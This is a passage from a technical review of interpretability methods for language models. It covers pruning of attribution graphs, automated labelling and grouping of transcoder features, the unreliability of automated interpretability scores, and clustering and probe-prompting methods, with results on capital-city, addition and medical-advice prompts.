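A more demanding test is to run the model with only the selected features and see whether it still gives the same answer. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) does this with cross-layer transcoders for two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. One of its tasks, indirect object identification, uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Each prompt is allowed a fixed number of features, with a feature counted once for each position where it is active.

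Faithfulness here is the share of the model's preference for the right name that the selected features reproduce. With 50 features, the best method reached 0.30 on Llama and 0.34 on Gemma, so a graph small enough for a person to read in an hour or two may reproduce only about a third of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. With 200 features, the method reached 0.43 and 0.55. Results varied a lot between prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.40 for Gemma at 50 features. Part of the shortfall probably also comes from the transcoder, since the test doesn't appear to include the error corrections that make a local replacement model match the original.

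Choosing features carefully still makes a big difference. Chen and colleagues needed about 4,000 randomly chosen active features to match the output of 100 selected ones. The selected features were also easier to describe when there were fewer of them. On a task of completing Python function documentation, they had one language model describe each feature and tested whether another could write text that activated the feature from the description alone. Gemma's features scored an average of 0.77 with a budget of 50 features per prompt and 0.62 with 100. The additional features apparently mattered less and were harder to understand.

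A reader may care most about whether a particular step survives, and heavy pruning can preserve it. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions like the Dallas one, with a US state or a country as the middle step, and pruned the Gemma-2 2B graphs at a threshold of 0.4, which left 40 to 80 nodes. In 99 of the 100 graphs, at least one feature represented the middle step. But this was an easy test, because one surviving feature was enough to pass and they knew which step to look for. Someone studying an unfamiliar behaviour would not know what was missing.

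### How the choice of units changes the size of a graph

The same threshold can leave very different numbers of nodes. Two of the graphs in this table come from Gemma-2 2B, and the others come from different models and prompts, so the rows show only the rough scale.

| Source | Units | Pruning rule | Nodes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, acronym prompt | Cross-layer features | Top 70% of influence | 27 |
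| Patel and colleagues, 15 varied prompts | Per-layer features | Top 70% of influence | About 585 |
| Patel and colleagues, questions about capitals | Per-layer features | Top 40% of influence | 40–80 |
| Arora and colleagues, Dallas question | Neurons | Each neuron has at least 0.5% of the output score | 257 |

Per-layer features are probably one reason for the factor of 20 between the top two rows, because each time a signal repeats in a later layer, it adds another node that the threshold has to cover. But in the joint post, Lindsey and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 were "not dramatically worse" than cross-layer ones, although cross-layer transcoders generally did better even with the same number of parameters. Someone without the resources to train a cross-layer transcoder can still get usable graphs, but will have longer paths to read.

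Researchers can make a graph smaller either by training the transcoder to use fewer features or by pruning afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two approaches by training GPT-2 transcoders with different numbers of active features and pruning their graphs by different amounts. For a given final size, neither approach alone was best. They recommend training the transcoder to leave about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the reader wants, then pruning the excess. This makes sense, because the training penalty selects features before anyone has picked an answer to study, while pruning works backward from one particular answer. Pruning also can't recover a feature that the transcoder never learned.

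Bringing the replacement model's output closer to the original model's does not guarantee a better graph. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a GPT-2 transcoder further to do this, the difference between the two outputs fell by about 40%, but the replacement score got slightly worse, from 0.723 to 0.705.

A graph built from neurons doesn't use a transcoder, so it has no reconstruction errors. Arora and colleagues made one for the Dallas prompt in Llama 3.1 8B. They left out 12 neurons by hand, and their software found 257 with a large enough effect. From these they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which formed the same six groups that Anthropic had found in Claude. They write that a reasonably comprehensive neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. The hand-annotated graph of the same prompt for Gemma has 22 feature nodes. In both cases pruning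 left a much larger graph, and a person chose the final twenty or so nodes.

Arora and colleagues also use the words faithfulness and completeness, but define them differently. They replace neurons with their average activity and observe the effect on the answer. Faithfulness is high if the model still gives the answer when they average everything outside the circuit. Completeness measures how much of the behaviour remains when they average the circuit itself, so its ideal value is 0, whereas the ideal value of Anthropic's completeness score is 1.

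### Merging nodes instead of deleting them

Software can also merge the nodes that one feature has at different positions. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) does this for graphs of FLUX.1[schnell], an open text-to-image model. Merging matters more here than for a short sentence because each image has 1,024 positions. Each graph explains the activity of one feature at one position, and the graphs for image features have a median of 10,356 nodes. Adding up each feature's edges over all positions reduces the median to 900, and pruning reduces it further to 310.

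Merging mostly removes error and input nodes, which nobody would have tried to label. The software traces at most 1,000 feature nodes per graph, and a merged graph can have no more than 66 error and input nodes. The median merged graph has 900 nodes, so more than 830 of them must be features. Merging cut the total number of nodes by a factor of about 12 but the number of features by at most a sixth.

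Merging can also hide part of the mechanism. If a feature supports the target at one position and suppresses it at another, its two edges partly cancel and the merged edge looks unimportant. Mazur and colleagues merge only after building the graph, so this cancellation can't stop the software from finding a feature, and they store a map of where each feature was active. In a language model, the positions are often part of the explanation. For example, if the Gemma graph merged the Texas feature's nodes at "Dallas" and "is", it would no longer show that the information had reached the end of the sentence.

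They also found that pruning the whole graph by a single influence ranking can delete an entire region that takes part in the mechanism, because image features are concentrated in late layers and text features in early ones. They avoid this by applying the 80% threshold separately to image and text features.

Pruning increased the graphs' average error, the share of the target's input that a graph fails to account for, from 7.9% to 12.4% for image features and from 5.1% to 9.1% for text features. Larger graphs were only slightly more accurate. Tripling the number of features that the software could trace, from 500 to 1,500, raised the graphs' agreement with interventions on the original model from 0.66 to 0.69, while the number of nodes left after pruning roughly doubled, from 317 to 652.

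Other methods merge different features. In *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) cluster connected nodes before searching for the important ones. Their circuits still have 49 to 347 nodes, and they doubt whether people can interpret circuits of more than several hundred.

### Strong features that explain little, and weak ones that explain a lot

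Pruning by influence keeps "boring" features, such as those that represent only the fact that a prompt involves numbers, and these count toward the threshold. If such features held 60% of the total influence, a threshold of 0.7 would leave only 10 percentage points for the features that do the calculation. Patel and colleagues tell their labelling model not to form groups for patterns such as stop words ("the", "of") and punctuation, presumably because these features survive pruning too.

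Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing related prompts and ignoring the features that are active on all of them. Chen and colleagues use a similar method, which scores a feature by how much its activity differs between the original prompt and a corrupted version, multiplied by the estimated effect of that difference on the answer. A feature that is equally active on both prompts scores zero, however strong it is. But researchers need some idea of which difference matters before they can write the corrupted prompt, so this approach loses some of the advantage of starting without a guess. Arora and colleagues point out that for many interesting behaviours researchers may have no such idea.

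Pruning can also delete weak features that matter in combination with others. Chen and colleagues found a layer 0 feature in Llama-3.2-1B that is active on words beginning with J, such as "Java" and "Jacob". Its score was just below the cutoff, but it strengthened the effect of a layer 5 feature for given names, probably because the letter is a clue that "Jacob" is a name. A reader of the pruned graph would see the name feature but not one of the clues it depends on.

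To find such cases, Chen and colleagues measure synergy, which is how much of the model's behaviour two features restore together minus the sum of what each restores alone. If two features restore 0.02 and 0.10 alone but 0.28 together, their synergy is 0.16. Testing every pair would take too long, so they measure the synergy of each feature near the cutoff with eight of the features already selected, and move it up the ranking if the typical synergy is positive.

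With this change, 50 features matched the model's output on the name task about as well as 75 features chosen by influence-like scores alone, which would reduce the labelling work by a third. The advantage almost disappears at 100 features and is gone at 200. On Gemma, a simpler method that patches one feature at a time did just as well with 50 features.

That simpler method had a different problem on larger graphs. Changing a single feature often had no effect because other features made up for it, so a group of near-duplicates can be essential to the answer even though each one looks dispensable on its own. On average, only about 185 features per prompt had any measurable effect in Gemma and about 255 in Llama, so beyond roughly 200 features the method was choosing at random.

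Pruning also leaves the remaining nodes unlabelled. Labelling the 40 to 80 nodes in Patel and colleagues' most heavily pruned graphs would take two to four hours at three minutes per node, roughly the pace estimated earlier for hand-annotated graphs.

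## Can a language model group features by reading their descriptions?

Labelling and grouping the features left after pruning was still manual work in March 2025. Ameisen and colleagues trusted human labels more than automatic ones, and they had found no clustering method that covered every group they needed.

The researchers also got many labels wrong when they labelled addition features by hand, and they struggled to tell apart features that respond to rough number ranges of different widths. They could not always tell whether a feature responded only to certain numbers or whether those numbers were just common in the text sample. They expected to do worse on a subject like refusals, where a model may have dozens of slightly different features, and thought such fine distinctions might need better-than-human automatic labelling.

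They did not measure how coherent their groups were and left readers to check them, so there is no firm human standard for judging an automatic method. Such a method may not need to be very accurate, though, because Ameisen and colleagues found that even imperfect labels for the abstract middle-layer features revealed a lot of structure.

### How software labels a single feature

Automated interpretability means having a language model describe features and then scoring how well each description predicts the feature's behaviour. OpenAI researchers introduced it for neurons in 2023. One model, the explainer, reads text examples in which the feature was active and writes a description, such as "place names in Texas". Another model, the scorer, has to predict the feature's behaviour on other text from the description alone. There are three common ways to score a description:

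- **Simulation:** The scorer predicts how active the feature is on every token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activity.
- **Detection:** The scorer reads several passages and decides which of them activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing:** The passages have some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the description.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released a free pipeline that uses a language model to describe features. The group estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. It also found the descriptions similar to those that people write.

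### From descriptions to groups

In August 2026, Patel and colleagues tried to automate the grouping in what they considered the simplest way, by giving a language model the descriptions and asking it to sort them. They worked with per-layer features of Gemma-2 2B and used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, for every step.

1. **Describe each feature.** GPT-5 mini receives five text examples, the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses, and the prompt. It writes a short label with a few words of detail.
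2. **Form the groups.** It receives the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, along with the prompt and Gemma's three likeliest next tokens. It names the groups, puts features into them and leaves out any that seem irrelevant.
3. **Assign the rest.** It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50. Each one joins an existing group, stays ungrouped or, rarely, starts a new group.
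4. **Refine.** It merges equivalent groups, drops irrelevant ones, and moves features that are clearly in the wrong place.

The instructions contain much of what an experienced tracer knows. GPT-5 mini has to separate features that represent a concept, features that make the model say it, and features that suppress it. It also has to choose how finely to divide the groups, depending on the prompt being traced. On the Dallas question, for example, the surrounding Southern states might share one group while Texas has its own.

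Annotating a graph this way costs between about 5 and 60 cents, depending on its size.

### Are the groups as good as human ones?

Patel and colleagues compared the pipeline's groups with those made by people on the 15 hand-annotated graphs from the circuit-tracer library. For both kinds of group, GPT-5 mini wrote a group description from the descriptions of the member features. A language model judge then took two tests.

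- **Feature detection:** The judge sees the group description and ten feature descriptions, one of which comes from the group, and has to pick that one. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.
- **Text detection:** The judge sees the group description and ten text examples, five of which come from features in the group, and has to pick those five. Guessing would get 50% right.

The wrong options in both tests came from ungrouped features in the same graph.

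| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped per graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 34 |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 27 |
| Automatic, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 49 |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 208 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | Not reported |

The automatic groups clearly beat the human ones on feature detection, but this test favours the pipeline because GPT-5 mini grouped features with similar descriptions and the test measured how similar the descriptions in each group were. People also group features by their connections and their role on the prompt. For example, putting the "synergy" feature in the "Michael Jordan" group, as Ameisen and colleagues did, would lower that group's score.

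The wrong options probably also made the test harder for the human groups. The annotators grouped about 34 of roughly 585 features in each graph, so many of the features they left out would have fitted their groups. When the pipeline processed the whole graph, it grouped most of the relevant features, so the leftovers were easier to rule out. This may partly explain why feature detection rose from about 82% to 93%.

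Text detection is a fairer comparison because the judge reads real text instead of descriptions of features. On this test, the groups made by humans and the groups made automatically scored about the same.

Replacing the judge made little difference. With Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the automatic groups were still far ahead on feature detection, and the human groups were about one percentage point ahead on text detection. So GPT-5 mini was probably not scoring its own work too highly. But all three judges used descriptions that GPT-5 mini had written, so any mistake in a description affected both the groups and the test. In a separate check, a judge given the evidence for one feature and ten possible descriptions chose the right one 79.9% of the time.

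Some automatic groups were more informative than the human ones. On the French prompt for "the season after spring is called", the pipeline produced a "say summer" group, whereas the human annotator had a broad group for seasons and times of year. Each of the 15 graphs has only one human annotation, though, so the comparison can't show how much two people would have agreed.

### Finding the hidden step in a capital question

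Patel and colleagues also tested whether the groups reveal a mechanism, using their 100 questions like the Dallas one. In 97 of them, the pipeline formed a group for the middle step, the state or country. In two others, GPT-5 mini left the feature for that step ungrouped. The last graph had no such feature after pruning, so the pipeline grouped the middle step in 97 of the 99 graphs where it could have.

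They then changed the activity of these groups in Gemma. Switching a group off generally made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its activity made the answer more likely, both for questions Gemma had answered correctly and for those it had got wrong. These results are better evidence than the detection scores.

Passing the test doesn't show that the groups have the right members. A group with half of the Texas features and one unrelated feature would probably pass too, and pruning had already selected features with a strong influence on the answer.

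The task was also easy for GPT-5 mini because it could presumably use the fact that Dallas is in Texas to predict a Texas group before reading any descriptions. The instructions limit such guessing by requiring group names to come only from the descriptions. But they also require it to keep groups that represent intermediate reasoning steps, and favour keeping neighbouring states and nearby countries. That advice suits questions about capitals well, but a researcher studying an unfamiliar behaviour would not know what to replace it with.

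The pipeline also depends on features that are easy to describe. When Patel and colleagues ran it on Gemma's neurons for the same questions, it grouped only 21.6% of them, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. On a question about Burlington, it formed a Vermont group from the transcoder features but not from the neurons.

### Coherent groups that miss the calculation

Addition was a harder test. Anthropic's researchers had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers along parallel paths, with one computing the last digit exactly and another estimating the size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran the pipeline on about 200 addition problems to see whether the groups would show anything similar in Gemma.

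They mostly did not. A language model sorted the names of all 1,885 groups into categories:

| What the group name describes | Number of groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the problem, such as "plus sign" | 1,228 | 65% |
| Saying a number | 542 | 29% |
| A step in the arithmetic | 12 | 1% |
| Something else | 103 | 5% |

Yet on 20 of these graphs the groups scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. The feature detection score is higher than that of the human-made groups on the 15 reference graphs, even though almost none of the names described how Gemma adds. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure.

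It isn't clear how much of this failure is due to GPT-5 mini. It had five text examples per feature, and numbers in ordinary text are often years or prices, which may be why some groups had names like "year digits". Ameisen and colleagues also mislabelled addition features when they relied on text examples, so a person with the same five examples would probably have done badly too. Gemma's features may also represent the calculation less cleanly than Claude's.

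### Random models can score well too

High scores can be misleading even for single features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Sparse autoencoders are similar to transcoders but learn to reconstruct a model's activations instead of imitating its MLP layers. A random model has learned nothing from text, so its features can't reflect learned computation.

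Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each autoencoder, and Heap and colleagues scored the descriptions by fuzzing. The scores for the trained and random models were often similar, especially for the larger models. They were about chance only in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared.

A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* suggested that an autoencoder can learn features active on a single token even from a random model, because the model treats the same word in the same way each time. These features are the easiest to describe and predict. The data from Heap and colleagues fit this explanation. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in the random models they mostly stayed tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average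 scores fail to show autoencoders learning more from a trained model, not that they learn nothing more.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, ran a similar comparison on a Pythia model with about a billion parameters. Detection scores were slightly higher for the trained model, but tests based on known concepts, such as a person's profession or the language of a text, separated the two models much more clearly. The team suggested that using detection instead of fuzzing might explain part of the difference from the earlier result.

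However, detection does not solve the problem. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features from a randomly initialised GPT-2 can also get high detection scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result without randomising the language model. An autoencoder with parts fixed at or near random values had an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one.

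Patel and colleagues' text detection test applies the same idea to groups. A group of features that are all active on the word "capital" would be easy to describe and probably score well even in a random model. Their baseline of random groups shows that the pipeline's groups are more coherent than chance, but not that they reflect anything the model learned.

### How far to trust an individual score

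Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that these scores are too unstable for individual features to help a researcher short of time choose which labels to check by hand. They varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the explainer model and the wording of the descriptions. Detection was the most stable method, and fuzzing was unreliable throughout. Average scores changed little in most conditions, but even with detection, the ten highest-scoring features in two draws of examples overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

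The averages over Patel and colleagues' 15 graphs are probably fairly stable, but a high score for one group is weak evidence that the group needs no checking.

Scores can also reflect how researchers built the test. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Xupeng Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia for 500 GPT-2 features. The examples that activate a feature are 17 tokens long and almost always have the strongest activity on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without reading the description, had an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.838 for the language models that did the original scoring.

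Neuronpedia does not store which tokens were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the code. With randomly placed marks in the non-activating examples, the rule's score fell to 0.880. Chen also found little sign that the language models used the shortcut, since they rarely followed the rule in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. A score means little without the score of the best rule that ignores the description. Patel and colleagues' text test is less exposed to this shortcut because the wrong options are also passages that strongly activated some feature, with the key tokens highlighted the same way.

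### What a stronger annotator could fix

Patel and colleagues tried only GPT-5 mini as an annotator, and it is far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The choice of model matters, since EleutherAI found that open models described features somewhat worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A stronger model might write more accurate descriptions or split a vague group such as "digit tokens" into more useful ones, so the published results probably understate what this approach can do now.

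But a better annotator would still lack some information. The pipeline doesn't give GPT-5 mini a feature's layer, its position in the prompt, or the graph's edges. Without the edges, it can't check whether the members of a group activate one another or push later nodes in the same direction.

One feature in the Dallas graph is active on "capital" in financial text, and GPT-5 mini labelled it "capital (economics)". Under the refining instructions, features for the wrong sense of a word go into a separate group. But this feature was active on the Dallas prompt, so it may be helping to produce the name of a capital city, and a person might then reasonably group it with the other "capital" features. Its edges would help to show where it belongs. Patel and colleagues suggest adding this kind of information to their pipeline, while *ADAG* (2026) describes a method that groups features by their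 causal role from the start.

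## Can features be grouped by what they do in the model?

GPT-5 mini grouped features by their descriptions, with no information about how they behaved inside Gemma on the prompt in question. Two other systems group them by measurements instead. *ADAG*, released in April 2026 by the team that built the neuron graph of the Dallas prompt, groups neurons by the prompt tokens that drive them and the answers they favour. Probe prompting, which Giuseppe Birardi first described in November 2025 and revised with Gonçalo Paulo in June 2026, groups features by their responses to a few specially written test prompts. Both systems use language models, but not to do the grouping.

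### Why nearby text can mislead

A person labelling a feature usually reads the words around the token where it was active and a list of the tokens it promotes most directly. The ADAG paper argues that both kinds of evidence have a "locality bias", because they leave out how distant parts of the text influence the feature and how the feature influences them.

The team picked 128 random neurons from every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and collected the passages that activated each one most strongly. They then calculated how much each earlier token contributed to each activation. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers. After that, neurons depended more and more on text further back. These results exclude the special token that begins every text, which received most of the attribution in later layers.

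Neurons can also affect the output at later positions. In layer 0, the neuron that contributed most to the next token was at an earlier position more than half the time. In the Dallas prompt, neurons active on "Dallas" help produce "Austin" only after attention has carried their output to the end of the sentence, so a labeller who looks only at the tokens they would promote right after "Dallas" may not see "Austin".

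### Attribution profiles

ADAG replaces the text examples with an attribution profile, which consists of two lists of numbers for each neuron on each prompt:

input attribution of token i = x_i · ∂m/∂x_i

output contribution to candidate j = m × ∂y_j/∂m

Here m is the neuron's activation, x_i is the vector for prompt token i, and y_j is the model's score for a candidate next token. By default, the candidates are the five most likely tokens. The gradient ∂m/∂x_i measures how fast the activation changes as the token's vector changes, and multiplying it by the vector gives the token's contribution. As in an attribution graph, the software first freezes attention and the other nonlinear steps at their values on that prompt. A profile covers every step from the prompt to the neuron and from the neuron to the answer, while an edge in a graph covers only one.

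Two neurons probably play the same role if both of their lists match. The software compares each pair of lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists have the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. It sets negative values to zero and combines the input similarity a with the output similarity b through their harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b). The harmonic mean stays low if either number is low, as these invented pairs show:

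| Two neurons that both depend on "Dallas" | a | b | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both raise "Austin" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| They raise different answers | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| One raises "Austin", the other lowers it | 0.9 | 0 (was −0.8) | 0.45 | 0 |

With an ordinary mean, the last pair could end up in the same group, and silencing that group would remove both a push toward "Austin" and a push away from it. The software averages the harmonic mean over all prompts where both neurons remain after pruning. Pairs that never occur together get a similarity of zero.

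### From similarities to clusters

The table of similarities S describes a network in which similar neurons have strong links. Spectral clustering divides such a network into k pieces while cutting as little link strength as possible. The software calculates

L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

where D is a diagonal table that holds each neuron's total similarity to all the others. It takes the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues and uses them as coordinates, which places strongly linked neurons near one another. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the neurons into k clusters by distance.

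Dividing by D makes the software less likely to split off a few isolated neurons and leave the rest in one very large cluster. On a set of questions about state capitals, with 64 clusters, the standard deviation of the cluster sizes was 0.39 times their average with this step and 3.05 times without it. The ADAG team also counted pairs of neurons within a cluster that had opposite effects on every candidate answer. Such pairs made up 0.0% of pairs with their method and 10.3% with k-means applied directly to the profiles.

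The clusters still overlap a good deal. Their silhouette score was 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. This score compares how similar a neuron is to its own cluster with how similar it is to the nearest other cluster.

A person still has to choose k, the number of clusters. The team used 64 for capitals, 20 for a study of medical advice and 256 for addition, and gave no rule for choosing the number. A person also has to supply a set of related prompts, because the similarities must be averaged over many prompts to separate, for example, neurons for Texas from neurons for southern states.

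### Writing and scoring the descriptions

Each cluster gets two descriptions, one of what drives it and one of what it promotes. An explainer model writes each description from the cluster's average profile, and a simulator model scores it by predicting the profile's numbers from the description, as in the simulation method for single features. For inputs, both are small Llama models that the research lab Transluce had trained for this kind of task. For outputs, both are Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 then condenses the two descriptions into a label of one to three words.

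ADAG compared its language model's descriptions with an expert's on eight groups of neurons that people had already made for the Dallas prompt. The expert received the same information as the language model, and the same simulators scored both sets of descriptions. The language model averaged 0.774 on inputs, against 0.779 for the expert, and scored 0.812 on outputs, against 0.648.

The comparison gave the software an advantage, because it wrote 20 descriptions for each group and kept the one with the highest score. Going from 5 candidates to 20 raised the scores substantially, and an expert who wrote 20 drafts and had the simulator choose among them would presumably have done better too. The scores also measure whether Claude Haiku can use a description, and Claude Haiku wrote the software's output descriptions. With one expert and eight groups, the safest conclusion is that the expert and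 the software are roughly comparable, although the expert scored much higher on the input side of the "say Austin" group (0.665 against 0.437).

Labels for the same cluster also vary. One cluster from the capitals questions is labeled "small state names" in one of the paper's tables and "Delaware Wyoming" in another. Another cluster has a sensible final label, "Dallas Texas", but its input description mentions "hard drinks" and Virginia Beach as well as Dallas.

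### What happens when a cluster is silenced

ADAG checked the labels by setting all the neurons in a cluster to zero. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question. Without the "Dallas Texas" cluster, this fell to 52.7%, while "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. Without a cluster labelled "capital city first token", the model answered "Texas" with 93.4% probability, as expected if it still identified the state but not its capital. Of the 25 clusters tested on this question, 22 changed the probability of "Austin" by less than 2.5 percentage points.

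The same clusters gave mixed results for other cities. On the question whose answer is Atlanta, Llama usually preferred "Georgia", and silencing a cluster labelled "state name bias" put "Atlanta" ahead, so the label was a correct guide to fixing the error. But silencing the "Los Angeles California" cluster left "Sacramento" at 89.1%, only a few points below its level with most other clusters silenced. Neurons in other clusters may also carry the information that Los Angeles is in California, or the model may rely more on a shortcut for this question. Either way, a reader who assumed that "Los Angeles California" mattered as much as "Dallas Texas" would overestimate its importance.

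On Qwen3 32B, a larger open model, the team found a cleaner circuit but a more misleading label. Silencing the "Austin Dallas capital" cluster cut "Austin" from nearly 100% to 2.6%. Silencing a cluster labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" cut it further, to 1.0%. The team describes the Sacramento cluster as a broad group for capitals, which fits the result, but someone reading the graph of the Dallas question would probably skip a cluster with that label.

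### Addition

Grouping features by description had worked poorly on addition, but ADAG did much better. It traced all 10,000 two-digit addition problems in Llama and produced labeled clusters. One, "sums near 42", was active mainly for sums around 40 and 140, and another, "correct even operand sums", was active when the sum was even. Earlier work had found that the model adds by combining many rough rules of this sort, and ADAG recovered some of them without a person pointing them out.

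For the problem 18 + 24, the software drew a circuit of 57 clusters. The team tried silencing and doubling each cluster, and "42" remained the top answer every time. Some of the smaller changes in the output still make sense. Silencing "correct even operand sums" raised the combined probability of the odd numbers 41 and 43 by a few percentage points, as would be expected if that cluster favors even answers.

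Other changes contradict the labels. The model's main wrong answer was 18, the first number in the problem. One cluster is labeled "first operand echo", so silencing it should make 18 less likely. Silencing it instead raised the probability of 18 from roughly 8% to 24.4%, and doubling it reduced the probability to 0.3%, so the cluster evidently suppresses the echo.

### Clusters behind harmful medical advice

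The most practical test used a request that sometimes leads Llama to recommend a pill without checking what it is. Transluce had found the request by automated search and written about 150 variants of it, with success rates from 0% to 88.5%. The ADAG team traced all the variants, sorted the neurons into 20 clusters, and silenced or doubled each cluster on the original request. Claude Haiku judged 50 answers for each setting.

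| Cluster | Neurons | Harmful answers, cluster silenced | Harmful answers, cluster doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unchanged model) | – | 28% | 28% |
| "pills safety redirect" | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Cluster driven by one adjective in the request | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| "urgent medication reminders" | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| "medication safety deflection" | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| "safety refusal trigger" | 22 | 28% | 66% |

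Of the first two clusters in the table, one appears to steer the model toward safe advice and the other away from it. Silencing and doubling each cluster had the expected effects. Across the variants, the clusters' activity also correlated with the rate of harmful answers, at −0.70 and 0.71 respectively.

The remaining three are harder to explain. Silencing a "medication safety deflection" cluster should have made harmful advice more common, but harmful advice disappeared. Doubling a "safety refusal trigger" cluster should have produced more refusals, but the number of harmful answers more than doubled. The team thinks the "urgent medication reminders" cluster mostly handles general instruction-following, so its 0% result doesn't show that the cluster caused the harm.

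Part of the problem is that almost any change seemed to raise the rate. Doubling increased it for 17 of the 20 clusters. With 50 answers per setting, the 28% baseline has a standard error of about 6 points and might have been low by chance. Disturbing Llama may also make its answers less careful, whatever the disturbed neurons represent. The team did not report doubling random sets of neurons of the same size, which they would have needed to do to tell these explanations apart. Silencing "pills safety redirect" also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%.

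### Probe prompting: watching a feature on varied prompts

Probe prompting includes a control of that kind. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* applies the method to cross-layer transcoder features of Gemma-2 2B. The software keeps the features that account for 95% of the influence in a graph, usually 200 to 700. A language model receives the original prompt and a list of concepts that should appear in the graph. It then writes four or five test prompts, or probes, that resemble the original but vary one concept at a time. For a question about Wilmington, one probe names Delaware as a state, another gives Dover as its capital, and a third defines a capital city without naming any place.

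The software records each feature's activity on every token of every probe and condenses it into seven numbers, the feature's activation signature. These include how often the feature peaks on the same token, how many different tokens it peaks on, and whether those tokens are content words or function words such as "is" and "of". Another is the sparsity ratio, (peak − mean)/peak. A feature with a peak of 10 has a ratio of 0.9 if its mean is 1 and 0.4 if its mean is 6.

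Fixed rules then assign each feature a role. The software tries them in the order of this table and stops at the first that fits:

| Role | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Peaks on one token, in at least 80% of probes | Layer 0 feature active only on "iPhone" |
| Say X | Peaks consistently on function words, in layer 7 or later | Layer 11 feature active on "is" just before the answer |
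| Relationship | Active across much of the prompt (sparsity ratio below 0.45) | Layer 7 feature active on nearly every word about Delaware's capital |
| Concept | Most of what remains | Layer 4 feature active on "Edward", "Hopper" and words for his paintings |

Rules also determine the names. A dictionary or concept feature is named after the content word where it peaks most strongly. For a say-X feature, the software uses the nearest content word within seven tokens, searching forward from "is" and backward from "of". A feature that peaks on "is" before "Austin" becomes "Say (Austin)". The software groups features that share a role and name, and discards features whose role or name is inconsistent across the probes. One graph takes 14 to 24 minutes on a single GPU.

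Anyone can look up why the rules put a feature in a group, which is an advantage over a language model's judgement. But the rules are brittle. They rely on a list of 87 English function words, and they failed on a French prompt until Birardi added French words and probes. Birardi and Paulo tuned the thresholds by hand on a few pilot graphs. Moving any one of the main thresholds by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features, which is reassuring. However, their clustering analysis suggested that the features fall into between 8 and 13 natural types, depending on the method, rather than four.

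The names can also be too specific. Between the graphs for Dallas and Oakland, 15 features changed from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)", and four changed from "Texas" to "California". The paper treats these changes as appropriate. But a feature that takes part in both answers presumably favours capitals in general, and the rule names it after Austin because Austin is the capital in the Dallas probes. A person comparing the two graphs would probably call it "say a capital".

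### Swapping one answer for another

In the first version of the paper, Birardi tested only whether the features in a group behaved alike. The 2026 version tests whether the groups can change the model's answer. To turn the answer for Fort Wayne into the answer for a city in Minnesota, Birardi and Paulo multiplied the groups for Indiana and Indianapolis by −2 and amplified the Minnesota groups by a factor of 20. Gemma's next token changed from "Indianapolis" to "St", the start of "St. Paul". They did this for all 2,450 ordered pairs of the 50 states and for three smaller sets: authors of books, founders of companies, and first names of painters.

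A swap counted as a success if at least one distinctive word of the right answer appeared in the next ten tokens. This check was lenient, but it also applied to the controls.

Every graph has groups for the item in the question (the city), the step in between (the state) and the answer (the capital). The researchers tried all seven combinations of these, and searched for a better strength when a swap failed. Their headline figures count a pair as a success if any attempt worked:

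| Questions | Pairs | All groups, standard strength | Best combination overall | Best attempt for each pair | Random features, standard strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 31.4% | 43.6% | 72.8% | 4.6% |
| Book authors | 90 | 6.7% | 66.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Company founders | 132 | 23.5% | 34.1% | 41.7% | 0.5% |
| Painters' first names | 90 | 4.4% | 6.7% | 18.9% | 0.0% |

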